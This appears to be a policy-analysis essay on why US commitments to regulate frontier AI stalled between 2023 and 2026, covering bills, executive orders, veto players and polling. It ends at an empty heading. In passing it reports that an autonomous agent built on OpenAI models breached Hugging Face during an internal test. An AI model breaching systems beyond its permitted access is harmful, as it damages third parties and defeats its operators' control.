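# Why commitments to regulate frontier AI stall: political economy and political will

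## What was promised on frontier AI, and what counts as a stall?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies build them, at great cost, and a single model can draft a contract, write software or search a computer network for weak points. Since 2023, governments and the companies themselves have repeatedly promised to put these models under safety rules. Some of those promises became law. Others failed, were narrowed before adoption or stayed voluntary, even though senators and chief executives had publicly said they wanted rules soon.

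People usually explain stalled commitments to regulate frontier AI by saying that politicians lack the will. Political economy, the study of how interests and institutions shape what governments do, offers several other explanations: someone had the power to block the law, the firms that would pay for it fought harder than the people who would gain, its supporters split, or the opportunity passed. Choosing between these explanations requires a fair record of the promises, including those that were kept, and a definition of failure that doesn't assume every dead bill needs a special explanation.

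### What the law means by "frontier"

"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators look for measurable criteria. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American bills often set a high threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many also include a cost or revenue test. The compute test goes back to President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order. EU thresholds are lower, and regulators there can also designate a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk.

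According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill from July 2026, would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These thresholds exclude small firms. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Even if Congress passes it as drafted, the bill may not cover incidents like the one that prompted it. It applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, but the agent used a model OpenAI had not released, and the breach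 began inside an internal test.

### Five kinds of promise

A commitment here means a public promise by a government or company to adopt or follow a safety rule, whether or not the promise is legally binding. Commitments on frontier AI have taken five forms, which differ mainly in how easily the government or company can withdraw.

Company pledges are the easiest to abandon. Seven leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safeguards in July 2023. The Boston Globe's *The US regulates cars, radio, and TV. When will it regulate AI?* contrasted this early step with Congress's slow record on new technologies. The latest pledge is an accord that six companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. But on 3 December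 the companies set deadlines, agreeing to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a president can issue or revoke one with a signature. A statute is much harder to undo because a legislature has to vote again. Summit commitments are the least binding. At Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to manage the risks of their frontier models, but no court can enforce that pledge.

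Bills are hard to classify as promises because the members who introduce them commit only themselves, not Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in mid-2026. It has co-sponsors from both parties, so it is more than a gesture by two members, but it falls well short of a promise by the United States. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the text and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

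Governments have also promised institutions, and their record on these is better. The US AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden to evaluate advanced models, survived the change of president. WilmerHale's briefing *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that the government has renamed it twice, and the law firm expects Congress to ask how the institute's mission has changed. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, the institute had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release.

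### Three stages of a stall

A commitment stalls when it fails to deliver, which can happen at three stages. At the first, the measure is never adopted. In 2024, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

At the second stage the promisor weakens the measure before adopting it. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 is a good example because the earlier draft is on record. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider government review of such models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing them "after they've been proven safe". Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back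 Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

The order he signed twelve days later only gives developers the option of submitting models for review by federal cybersecurity agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The opening of the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, includes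 a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The last stage comes after adoption, when officials delay a rule, fail to enforce it or repeal it. Biden's 2023 order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) lasted less than fifteen months before Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

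Repeal and veto are easy to recognise, but weakening is harder to judge because it depends on which version of a bill is the baseline. New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to undergo outside evaluation. CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was absent from the signed text. California's SB 53 had no such requirement at first, gained one in July 2025 and lost it before the final version, so it ended up weaker than the July draft but not weaker than the original. The most important baseline is what the promisor first promised in public, which makes RAISE a clear case of weakening and SB 53 a doubtful one.

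A commitment also does not count as stalled just because it is voluntary. A company that keeps a voluntary pledge has delivered what it offered, even if it offered too little. The main problem with voluntary schemes is that outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone has kept them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finished the testing framework under the June order by the beginning of August but had still not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say who took part. The public has little to go on beyond a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

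### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table sets out thirteen commitments, among them several that their promisors delivered.

| Date | Who promised | Promise | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies | Voluntary safeguards | No federal law has made them binding | The Boston Globe, CSIS |
| October 2023 | President Biden | Order 14110 on safe and secure AI | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | AGORA |
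| Late 2023 | US and UK governments | Public institutes for AI safety | Both exist under new names | CSIS, WilmerHale |
| May 2024 | AI companies at Seoul | Safety frameworks for frontier models | Voluntary; some state laws contain similar duties | CSIS |
| June 2024 | European Union | AI Act, with rules for general-purpose models | Law, with a Code of Practice for such models | CSIS |
| 2024 | California legislature | SB 1047, with a shutdown duty | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | CSIS |
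| September 2025 | California | SB 53: published safety frameworks | Law; outside evaluation is optional | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York | RAISE Act: safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Law; outside evaluation is optional | CSIS |
| 2026 | Illinois | SB 315: similar duties, with compulsory outside evaluation | Approved, with the evaluation duty included | CSIS |
| June 2026 | President Trump | Voluntary federal review before release | In use; framework still secret in September | CBS News |
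| Mid-2026 | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | FRONTIER Act: audits, incident reports | Not law; Trahan is rewriting it | Lau and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Reps. Lieu and Moran | AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 2026 | Six AI companies | Accord on controls, audits and board oversight | First deadline is 31 December 2026 | CNA |

Thirteen items are too few to give a failure rate, and a different thirteen would give a different balance. The list does show that some measures pass. Every binding American rule on it comes from a state, and any explanation must account for that. The federal items are orders, voluntary agreements and bills that have not passed.

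CSIS also concludes from the state record that the heaviest proposals failed, while lighter ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 fits this pattern, since none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains one. Illinois fits less well because its legislators kept mandatory outside evaluation, which New York and California had dropped. A demanding provision can therefore survive in some states.

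### How rarely Congress passes anything

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but it passes only about one in sixty bills on any subject.

*US Congress Legislature*, a running count by the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists 344 completed measures out of 16,601 introduced in 2019–2020 (2.1%), 365 out of 17,823 in 2021–2022 (2.0%) and 275 out of 19,315 in 2023–2024 (1.4%). These rates slightly understate how often bills become law, because the introduced measures include resolutions that only express an opinion or settle a chamber's internal business and could never become law.

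The 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024 and received the first wave of AI proposals, enacted about 1.7% of the bills and joint resolutions introduced. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) counts 10,617 of these in the first session, and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) counts 5,937 in the second, for a total of 16,554. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 public laws for the first session, and the Archives' list for the second has 240, for a total of 274. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported fewer new laws than in any other Congress since at least the 1980s, and blamed brinkmanship between a Republican House and a Democratic Senate and White House.

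The current Congress has a lower completion rate so far, with 101 of 16,767 measures completed by mid-June 2026. The comparison won't be fair until the session closes in January, because laws tend to pass near the end of a Congress, as the jump from 34 to 240 shows.

Most bills fail early. In the 118th Congress, the House passed 660 of the 10,556 bills its members introduced, about 6%. Bills that pass the House do much better. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Where Bills Die* (2024) followed such bills to the Senate over three Congresses and found that 28% became law on their own and another 7 or 8% became law as part of other bills, while more than half died in a Senate committee without a hearing. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Very few bills at that stage become law, so its failure to pass does not by itself call for an explanation specific to AI.

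Failure despite wide declared support does need explaining. The 1.7% figure pools bills that party leaders want with bills that a member introduces to please a constituent, and AI safety seemed to be something leaders wanted. In 2023 The Boston Globe quoted Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, saying there was "no time for waste or delay", Republican senator Mike Rounds wanting to "get ahead of this", and Microsoft's president Brad Smith telling Washington to "move quickly". OpenAI was asking for licences for powerful models. In November 2026 Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, another law firm's survey, still found support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers.

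According to the same survey, the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors in a House of 435. The puzzle is why there is so little support for any one bill when support for regulating AI is broad.

Congress is generally slow to regulate new technology. It gave the government power over railway prices more than half a century after the first public steam railway, although it regulated nuclear power within a year of the first atomic bombs. Three years without an AI law is ordinary by the railway standard. However, the base rate for bills does not excuse delays outside Congress. Trump could have signed the May draft of his order as it was, without any committee's approval.

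### Five explanations for one stalled bill

The FRONTIER Act shows how the explanations differ. As introduced, it would preempt (override) state law by stopping states from imposing their own new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would preempt only the weaker state rules and let stricter ones stand.

- **Political will** means committed support among enough decision makers for a particular solution to a problem they recognise; if that is missing, members worry about frontier AI but too few care about this remedy to spend votes and floor time on it.
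- **Veto players** are the people or bodies whose agreement a change in policy requires, and on this account the bill is stuck because the House, the Senate and the president must all accept it, while Trump, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), remained opposed to regulation in September.
- **Interest groups** are organised bodies that press for policy on behalf of their members or cause, and here a few developers would bear the cost of audits and have every reason to resist them, while the benefits would spread thinly over everyone else.
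- **Coalitions** are sets of actors who back the same policy, often for different reasons, and this one has cracked because its two sponsors have yet to agree on how far a federal law should override the states.
- **Reform windows** are short periods when a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and the one that opened with the Hugging Face breach in July was "essentially shut" before the November elections, in the words of Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

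These accounts can all be partly true. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), an early post-mortem, combines two of them. It argues that the policy window ChatGPT opened in late 2022 was too small for what safety advocates attempted, and that their attempt left behind an organised opposition that would not need time to assemble again.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens next. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, while Trump remains president. If Congress had lacked only the will to act, a frontier AI bill should start to advance. If the president is the obstacle, a bill could pass both chambers and he could still veto it.

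## Is the problem a lack of political will?

There is a decent case that the problem is a lack of political will. By September 2026 Congress had what it needed to write a law. A bipartisan House task force had reported in 2024, Obernolte and Trahan had written a bill, and leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they supported letting independent watchdogs assess how companies develop their models. Yet *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, an NPR story carried by WYSO that month, reported that party leaders on both sides had shown little interest in the bill and others like it, and that most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election. If a frontier AI bill starts to move in January, when Democrats take over both chambers, that would somewhat strengthen the case.

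People with opposed interests made the same complaint. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a research and advocacy group, said Congress had "essentially fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while states such as Texas, Florida and Utah acted against the technology companies. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress and dislikes the spread of state AI laws, also saw "little energy being spent on actually writing those standards" in Washington. Neither man used the phrase "political will", but both described leaders who could act and hadn't. Their complaint is persuasive mainly because state legislators faced the same companies and the same technology, and some of them passed laws.

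### Johnson and Jeffries

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that the situation required "decisive congressional action immediately" to protect Americans' health and safety. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, agreed that AI was serious and had to be safe, but he wanted the companies to regulate themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said. He ruled out a moratorium, saying America would lose its lead over China.

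Johnson did not lack political will. He opposed government limits and said why, and more resolve would only have made him a more effective opponent. Jeffries wanted action, but a minority leader cannot schedule a vote, so he risked very little by demanding it. WYSO also reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. Waiting may have been sound tactics if they thought they could get a better bill, but it is hard to reconcile with a demand to act "immediately".

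The phrase "lack of political will" therefore covers leaders who oppose a measure, leaders who favour it but cannot deliver it, and leaders who could deliver it but won't accept the political consequences. Only the last group can fairly be accused of lacking will. A scheme from the scholar Malena helps to separate the three. Pedley (2024) uses it in *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a research note for the British government on stalled reforms in developing countries. Under this scheme, leaders must want the change, be able to make it, and face outside pressure that makes inaction politically damaging. In September, Johnson did not want the change and Jeffries lacked the power to make it. Polls are needed to judge whether voters had made inaction politically damaging for either man.

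### What political will would consist of

*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) set out to define political will in a way an analyst could check. In short, it defines political will as committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. The full definition has four parts.

The first is a sufficient set of decision makers, a group whose support would carry a measure through passage and implementation without a strong chance of a veto. Only people who can approve, implement or enforce a policy belong to it, which excludes lobbyists and campaigners, though they may sway its members. The officials who would run the policy are included because they can quietly sabotage a law they dislike.

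These people must also share an understanding of the problem, and it must be on the formal agenda, the list of things they have agreed to consider seriously. Post and colleagues suggest checking whether decision makers describe the problem in similar terms and whether rival descriptions have died down. Rival descriptions of the frontier AI problem had not died down. Jeffries talked about health and safety, while Johnson talked about China. An older example is Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for the elderly. For years it was heading for a serious funding gap, but politicians mostly saw an electoral problem, because any fix meant higher taxes, lower benefits or a fight over medical costs.

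Commitment is the hardest part of political will to observe because politicians can fake enthusiasm. Analysts have to rely on indirect signs: what a leader would lose by backing down, whether they have put staff and money behind the measure, and which constituents, donors or party leaders can punish them.

Finally, the decision makers need to back broadly the same workable solution. In the debate over Social Security, the American state pension, politicians of both parties agreed that a shortfall was coming, but some wanted private accounts and others wanted higher taxes with lower benefits. Neither plan was politically viable, and Congress did nothing substantial. The debate over frontier AI looks similar. Nicole Alvarez, an analyst at the Center for American Progress, told NPR that almost everyone in Washington wanted some policy response and that "the real fight" was over its form.

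The requirement that a solution could work is meant to exclude gestures, such as commissioning study after study, passing a programme without funding it, or sacking an official but leaving the system unchanged. Trump's June order would probably not pass this test, because its review of new models is voluntary, and Post and colleagues treat effective sanctions as one sign of seriousness.

Some define political will as a property of an individual rather than a group. *Understanding ‘Political Will’*, a paper on development policy, calls the common usage a vague catch-all and proposes a narrower meaning, a single politician's determination to say and do what will bring about a chosen result. Trahan seems to have that determination. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may push ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. An individual's determination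 is easier to observe than a group's, but it cannot explain why a bill fails. The FRONTIER Act has a determined sponsor and has not passed. Post and colleagues reject the individual definition for a similar reason, noting that one person's resolve amounts to political will only if that person is a dictator.

### Is the explanation circular?

In 1998 the development scholar Linn Hammergren called political will "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon", and added that people never define it except by its absence. If the only evidence that members of Congress lacked the will to regulate frontier AI is that they did not regulate it, the explanation is circular. Pedley quotes another scholar, Marquette, who compares the phrase to "a resigned shrug to end a difficult conversation". Politicians can use it to blame unnamed colleagues, and advocates can use it to avoid asking whether the proposal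 was any good.

Post and colleagues try to avoid this circularity by defining political will as an intention, which exists before anyone votes, but they only partly succeed. They describe a sufficient set as a combination of decision makers "implying success". If such a group exists, shares a view of the problem and is committed to the same workable law, the law will pass, more or less by definition. When a law fails, we can already guess that at least one of these four parts was missing, so blaming a lack of political will adds nothing. It is more useful to identify which part was missing. Post and colleagues would probably agree, since they offer their scheme as a tool for finding particular shortfalls and say that it is not a causal theory of policymaking.

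Pedley would rather look for collective action problems, in which people struggle to act together even when they agree. For example, one department leaves the work to another, or several ministers support a reform but cannot agree on the timing. This is a better starting point than complaining about character, but some of his cases suggest that leadership matters too. He cites a study of property tax reform in Sierra Leone, where the tax promised to benefit a large, disorganised public but threatened a few powerful owners. In the city of Makeni, collection stalled because the council would not challenge those owners or give up its opportunities for patronage. In Bo, the mayor and chief administrator led the effort in person. They published clear rules, heard objections and explained on a weekly radio programme where the money went. The two cities surely differed in other ways, but their leaders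 responded differently to much the same kind of opposition.

A case from Ghana also suggests that individual leaders matter but are not enough. For the first two years of the campaign for a domestic violence bill, the minister for women and children's affairs was among its opponents in government. Her successor supported it, but the bill still took six years to become law.

The Developmental Leadership Program's *Where does political will come from* describes will as something people build. Motivated individuals form coalitions that include some opportunists, and the coalitions then try to discredit the ideas that stand in their way. If that is right, a shortage of will often results from other political failures, and blaming it for a stalled bill leaves those failures unexamined.

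### Who has to be willing?

Judging whether a sufficient set of decision makers supports a bill requires knowing who can block it. Post and colleagues acknowledge this and use veto player theory to identify who can. The most careful version of the political-will explanation therefore already includes veto player theory, one of its supposed rivals.

Their own case study shows that this definition can give odd results. In early 2010 a Republican won a special election for a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost the 60 votes they needed to end debate on health-care reform. On this definition, political will would have fallen overnight even if none of the remaining senators had changed their views. The Democrats then had the House pass the bill that the Senate had already approved, and both chambers changed it through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in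 the Senate. This gives some support to the idea that political will matters, because the size of the sufficient set depended partly on how much procedural trouble the leaders were prepared to go to.

In the 1980s, most of Congress agreed that the country had too many military bases, but each closure threatened a local economy, and that area's representatives found ways to stop it. Congress then set up a bipartisan commission to list bases for closure. The president had to accept or reject the list as a whole, and Congress could block it only as a whole. Members still had the same reasons to protect their own districts, but the new voting rule was a large part of why bases closed. Someone who blamed the earlier failures on weak will would have called for more courage and overlooked the voting rule.

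Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any frontier AI bill that passes. Anyone who says in 2027 that "Congress lacks the will" should specify whether they mean the Democratic leaders, the four Republican senators those leaders need, or the president.

### Measuring will before the vote

An analyst can answer the charge of circularity by looking for sacrifices that politicians make before the outcome is known. Floor time is scarce, so a leader who gives a week of it to an AI bill has less for other business. Money for a regulator has to come out of another budget, and a member who breaks with a donor may lose the donation. Public promises also count when enough people are watching, because abandoning them is embarrassing. Post and colleagues list several such signs but offer no formula for combining them.

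By this measure, the record at the end of 2026 was thin. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents, but members give up almost nothing by joining a caucus. Creating a select committee on AI would require a larger sacrifice, because it would take territory from existing committees. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. By November, Lau and colleagues report, some of the members in line to lead the existing committees were trying to stop a select committee. Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a side, kept his post as Democratic leader in the Senate against Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Trahan risks the most with her rewrite, which may lose her a Republican partner, though it could also lose her Republican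 votes she would need later.

A leader who expects a veto has good reason not to spend floor time on a doomed bill, so the absence of political sacrifice does not prove a lack of commitment. Decisions that one person controls, such as Trump's executive order, are more informative. But even his choice of a weaker text than the May draft does not show weak will, since a president who dislikes regulation may have got the order he wanted.

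Jeffries will soon face a fairer test of his political will. As Speaker, he will have a majority of more than 80 seats and a large say over which bills reach the House floor. He can hold a vote on a frontier AI bill even if the Senate or the president will later block it. Most House bills never get a floor vote, so holding one would be some evidence of will. If he doesn't, his call for immediate action will look insincere. If the House passes a strong bill that then fails in the Senate or is vetoed, a lack of will among House Democrats cannot be the reason.

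### Do voters make inaction costly?

Polls can measure support, which is the side people take, or salience, which is how much the issue affects their vote. Politicians can safely ignore a popular measure that changes nobody's vote. Most public arguments about AI regulation cite support, but the pressure on Johnson or Jeffries would come from salience.

The best recent evidence on salience is NBC's exit poll from the November 2026 midterms. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, a striking share for an issue that party leaders had been dismissing two months earlier. But this result is not enough to support their view that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy. It groups AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a nearby construction site counts the same as one afraid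 of losing control of advanced models, and it doesn't show what either wants Congress to do. People also tend to rate an issue as more important when a pollster names it than when they have to think of it themselves.

Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014), in *Defining Public Will*, warn against treating majority opinion as the will of the public. They think several publics exist at once, and that public will requires a shared view of the problem and its remedy, and the resolve to keep acting together. An exit poll is a poor measure of that resolve because it records people's views on a single day.

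Other polls measure worry about AI. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for computer simulations of AI policy, cites figures from the Pew Research Center and the AI Policy Institute that put public worry at 66–87% for deepfakes, 56% for job losses and 55% for biased systems. None of these worries is about the safety of frontier models, and people who worry about deepfakes can still vote on other issues, such as food prices. The same paper cites polls in which concern about AI rose from 57% to 72% between 2022 and 2025. That was evidently not enough to get a frontier AI law through Congress, which passed none in those years.

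### Eleven measures, scored for salience and cost

Le and colleagues also tried to check whether salience predicts which AI rules governments adopt. They scored the salience of eleven real measures from 0 to 1, using polls as a guide, and relied on their own judgment to rate each measure's cost to industry. They expected governments to adopt measures the public cared about and industry could comply with cheaply.

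| Measure | Salience | Cost to industry | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or disclosure rule for election deepfakes | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on non-consensual AI imagery | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.80 | Low | Yes |
| Anti-discrimination law for AI | 0.55 | Medium | Yes |
| Outright ban on facial recognition | 0.53 | High | No |
| Executive directive on AI safety | 0.50 | Medium | Yes |
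| Binding transparency rules for general-purpose AI | 0.50 | High | Yes |
| Comprehensive federal AI law | 0.50 | High | No |
| Making voluntary company commitments binding | 0.50 | Low | No |
| Licensing and liability for frontier models | 0.40 | High | No |
| Binding frontier law under a pro-innovation government | 0.40 | High | No |

All three high-salience measures succeeded, and four of the five expensive ones failed. Le and colleagues attribute the success of the fifth, the transparency rules, to a strong regional culture of regulation, apparently the EU's. The adopted measures averaged 0.68 for salience, and the others averaged 0.47.

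This fits the idea that politicians respond to incentives, but eleven cases are very few. Six of the eleven measures succeeded, so three picked at random would all be successes about 12% of the time. The salience scores are also shaky because they treat the share of people who worry about a harm as the weight voters give it. The larger problem is that every high-salience measure in the table was also cheap. Cost alone separates the successes from the failures slightly better than salience does, because governments adopted five of the six measures with low or medium costs and one of the five expensive ones. We cannot tell from the data whether deepfake bans passed because voters cared or because hardly any company minded.

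A related test covered 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025. Language models played the politicians, companies and voters. The simulated politicians cared first about re-election and only a little about AI safety. The simulation predicted 37 of the 48 outcomes correctly without a separate term for political will, though it did much better on easy cases (95%) than on hard ones (66%). Because the models may have remembered some outcomes from their training data, Le and colleagues reversed the decisive incentive in five cases, and the prediction flipped every time. Both tests come from an appendix on an earlier version of the system, and Le and colleagues do not present them as findings of the new benchmark.

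Their data on Congress are more solid. Of 558 AI-related bills introduced since 2015, 14 became law, or 2.5%. The count covers AI bills of every kind and includes a Congress that has not finished, but it gives no sign that members are unusually reluctant to legislate on AI, since they pass few bills on most subjects. Neither the congressional count nor the eleven measures can show how politicians treat an expensive rule that voters care about. If the exit poll is roughly right, a House vote on the FRONTIER Act in 2027 would be one of the first chances to find out.

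## Who can block a frontier AI law in Congress?

If a House majority passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the Senate and the president would still have to agree before it became law. In his 2002 book *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis uses the title term for actors whose agreement is needed to change policy. He assumes that each one has a favourite policy, its ideal point, and will accept any proposal closer to that point than the status quo is. The win set is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. When it is empty, the existing rules stay, even if most of the players dislike them.

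Adding a veto player can shrink the win set (the proposals that could replace current policy) but never enlarge it, because the new player can only reject proposals the others would have accepted. The further apart the veto players' preferred policies are, the fewer proposals they will all accept, and the more stable policy becomes.

### A worked example

Suppose policies are placed on a scale from 0, no rules for frontier AI, to 10, a strict licensing system. The existing rules are at 2, and three veto players prefer 3, 5 and 8. Each player will accept any policy that is no further from its preference than the existing rules are. The player at 3 will therefore accept anything from 2 to 4, the player at 5 anything from 2 to 8, and the player at 8 anything from 2 to 10. All three accept only policies from 2 to 4, so the player who wants the least change sets the limit.

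If that player moved to 2.5, further from the other two, the win set would shrink to the space between 2 and 3. But adding a new player at 6 would not change it, because that player would accept everything the player at 3 accepts. The number of veto players is therefore a poor guide to whether a law can pass unless we also know their positions.

A fourth player at 1 thinks the existing rules are too strict and accepts only policies between 0 and 2. The other three accept only policies above 2, so adding this player empties the win set.

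Now suppose AI systems become much more capable, and the same rules protect so little that they are worth only 0.

| Ideal point | Accepts when the status quo is 2 | Accepts when the status quo is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 10 |
| 8 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Win set | Empty | 0 to 2 |

A weak law can now pass because even the most reluctant player prefers it to no law. But the law cannot go beyond 2, so the other three can at best get roughly the protection they had before the technology changed.

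### Committee chairs and the eight-committee problem

Tsebelis separates veto players from agenda setters, who choose the proposal that the veto players then accept or reject. If the status quo is at 2 and the veto players are at 3, 5 and 8, an agenda setter at 3 would propose 3, while one at 8 would propose just under 4. Either proposal would pass. When the win set is empty, no proposal can pass, so it makes no difference who sets the agenda.

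A committee chair mainly sets the agenda. Chairs run the hearings and decide which bills reach a vote, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains, and a bill that the chair ignores usually dies. This power falls short of a veto because a majority of the House can sign a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee. House Democrats also vote on who gets their party's chairs, so a chair who blocks a bill the party badly wants takes a risk. A bill's supporters have no similar way around the Senate.

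Obernolte and Trahan had to deal with House committees before they filed a bill. Their 269-page discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and workforce programmes as well as safety rules for the largest models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills instead. Those that went to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November.

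Splitting the draft meant the safety rules no longer had to wait for eight committee chairs. It also separated those rules from the research money and teacher grants, which might have won over members who don't care much about frontier AI.

Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so in January sponsors have to reintroduce them under new committee chairs. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is in line to lead the House Science Committee. She told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*) that AI was one of her three legislative priorities, although she thought party politics might make it harder to legislate on than quantum computing or fusion. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington will probably take over the Commerce Committee, which oversees the department where the government's AI safety researchers work.

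### Sixty senators, then the president

A bill that leaves committee still needs floor time. In September, Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week election recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

A bill can skip most Senate procedure if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this on 16 September with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the company would control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay. Paul's objection only kept the bill from skipping the usual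 procedure, although Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) treated it as a defeat for the bill. One senator cannot stop a bill that has 60 supporters and a leader who will give it floor time.

Most legislation needs sixty Senate votes to end debate. From January, Democrats will need four Republicans to reach that number, which looks achievable. In September, at least four Republican senators publicly supported some kind of law on dangerous AI: Kennedy, Josh Hawley of Missouri, the majority leader John Thune, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee. But they did not support the same law. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, which goes well beyond a switch controlled by the developer.

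The Senate has also reached 60 votes on a related question. Crowell & Moring report that senators voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on federal permits, which would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. The bill had not yet passed.

Overriding a presidential veto is much harder. It takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators, Democrats would need 11 Republicans. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats against 173, so they would also need up to 31 House Republicans.

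Abolishing the Senate's 60-vote rule would mainly help AI bills that Trump is willing to sign. Democrats could abolish it with a simple majority and then pass a bill without any Republican votes, but if Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators to override him. A bill with that much Republican support would already have the four Republican votes needed to end debate under the current rule.

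Trump may not be willing to sign much. On 14 September he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took as a hint that he would not sign new rules for AI. The same day, Solender reports, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". In the worked example, a weak law became possible because the player at 1 could see that the rules had stopped working. Trump does not seem to think the existing rules have stopped working, but he has signed an order and an accord on frontier AI, both voluntary, so he is not at 0 either. He might sign a mild enough bill, but nobody has measured where he or the senators stand, and the example does not show how mild the bill would have to be.

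### The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar

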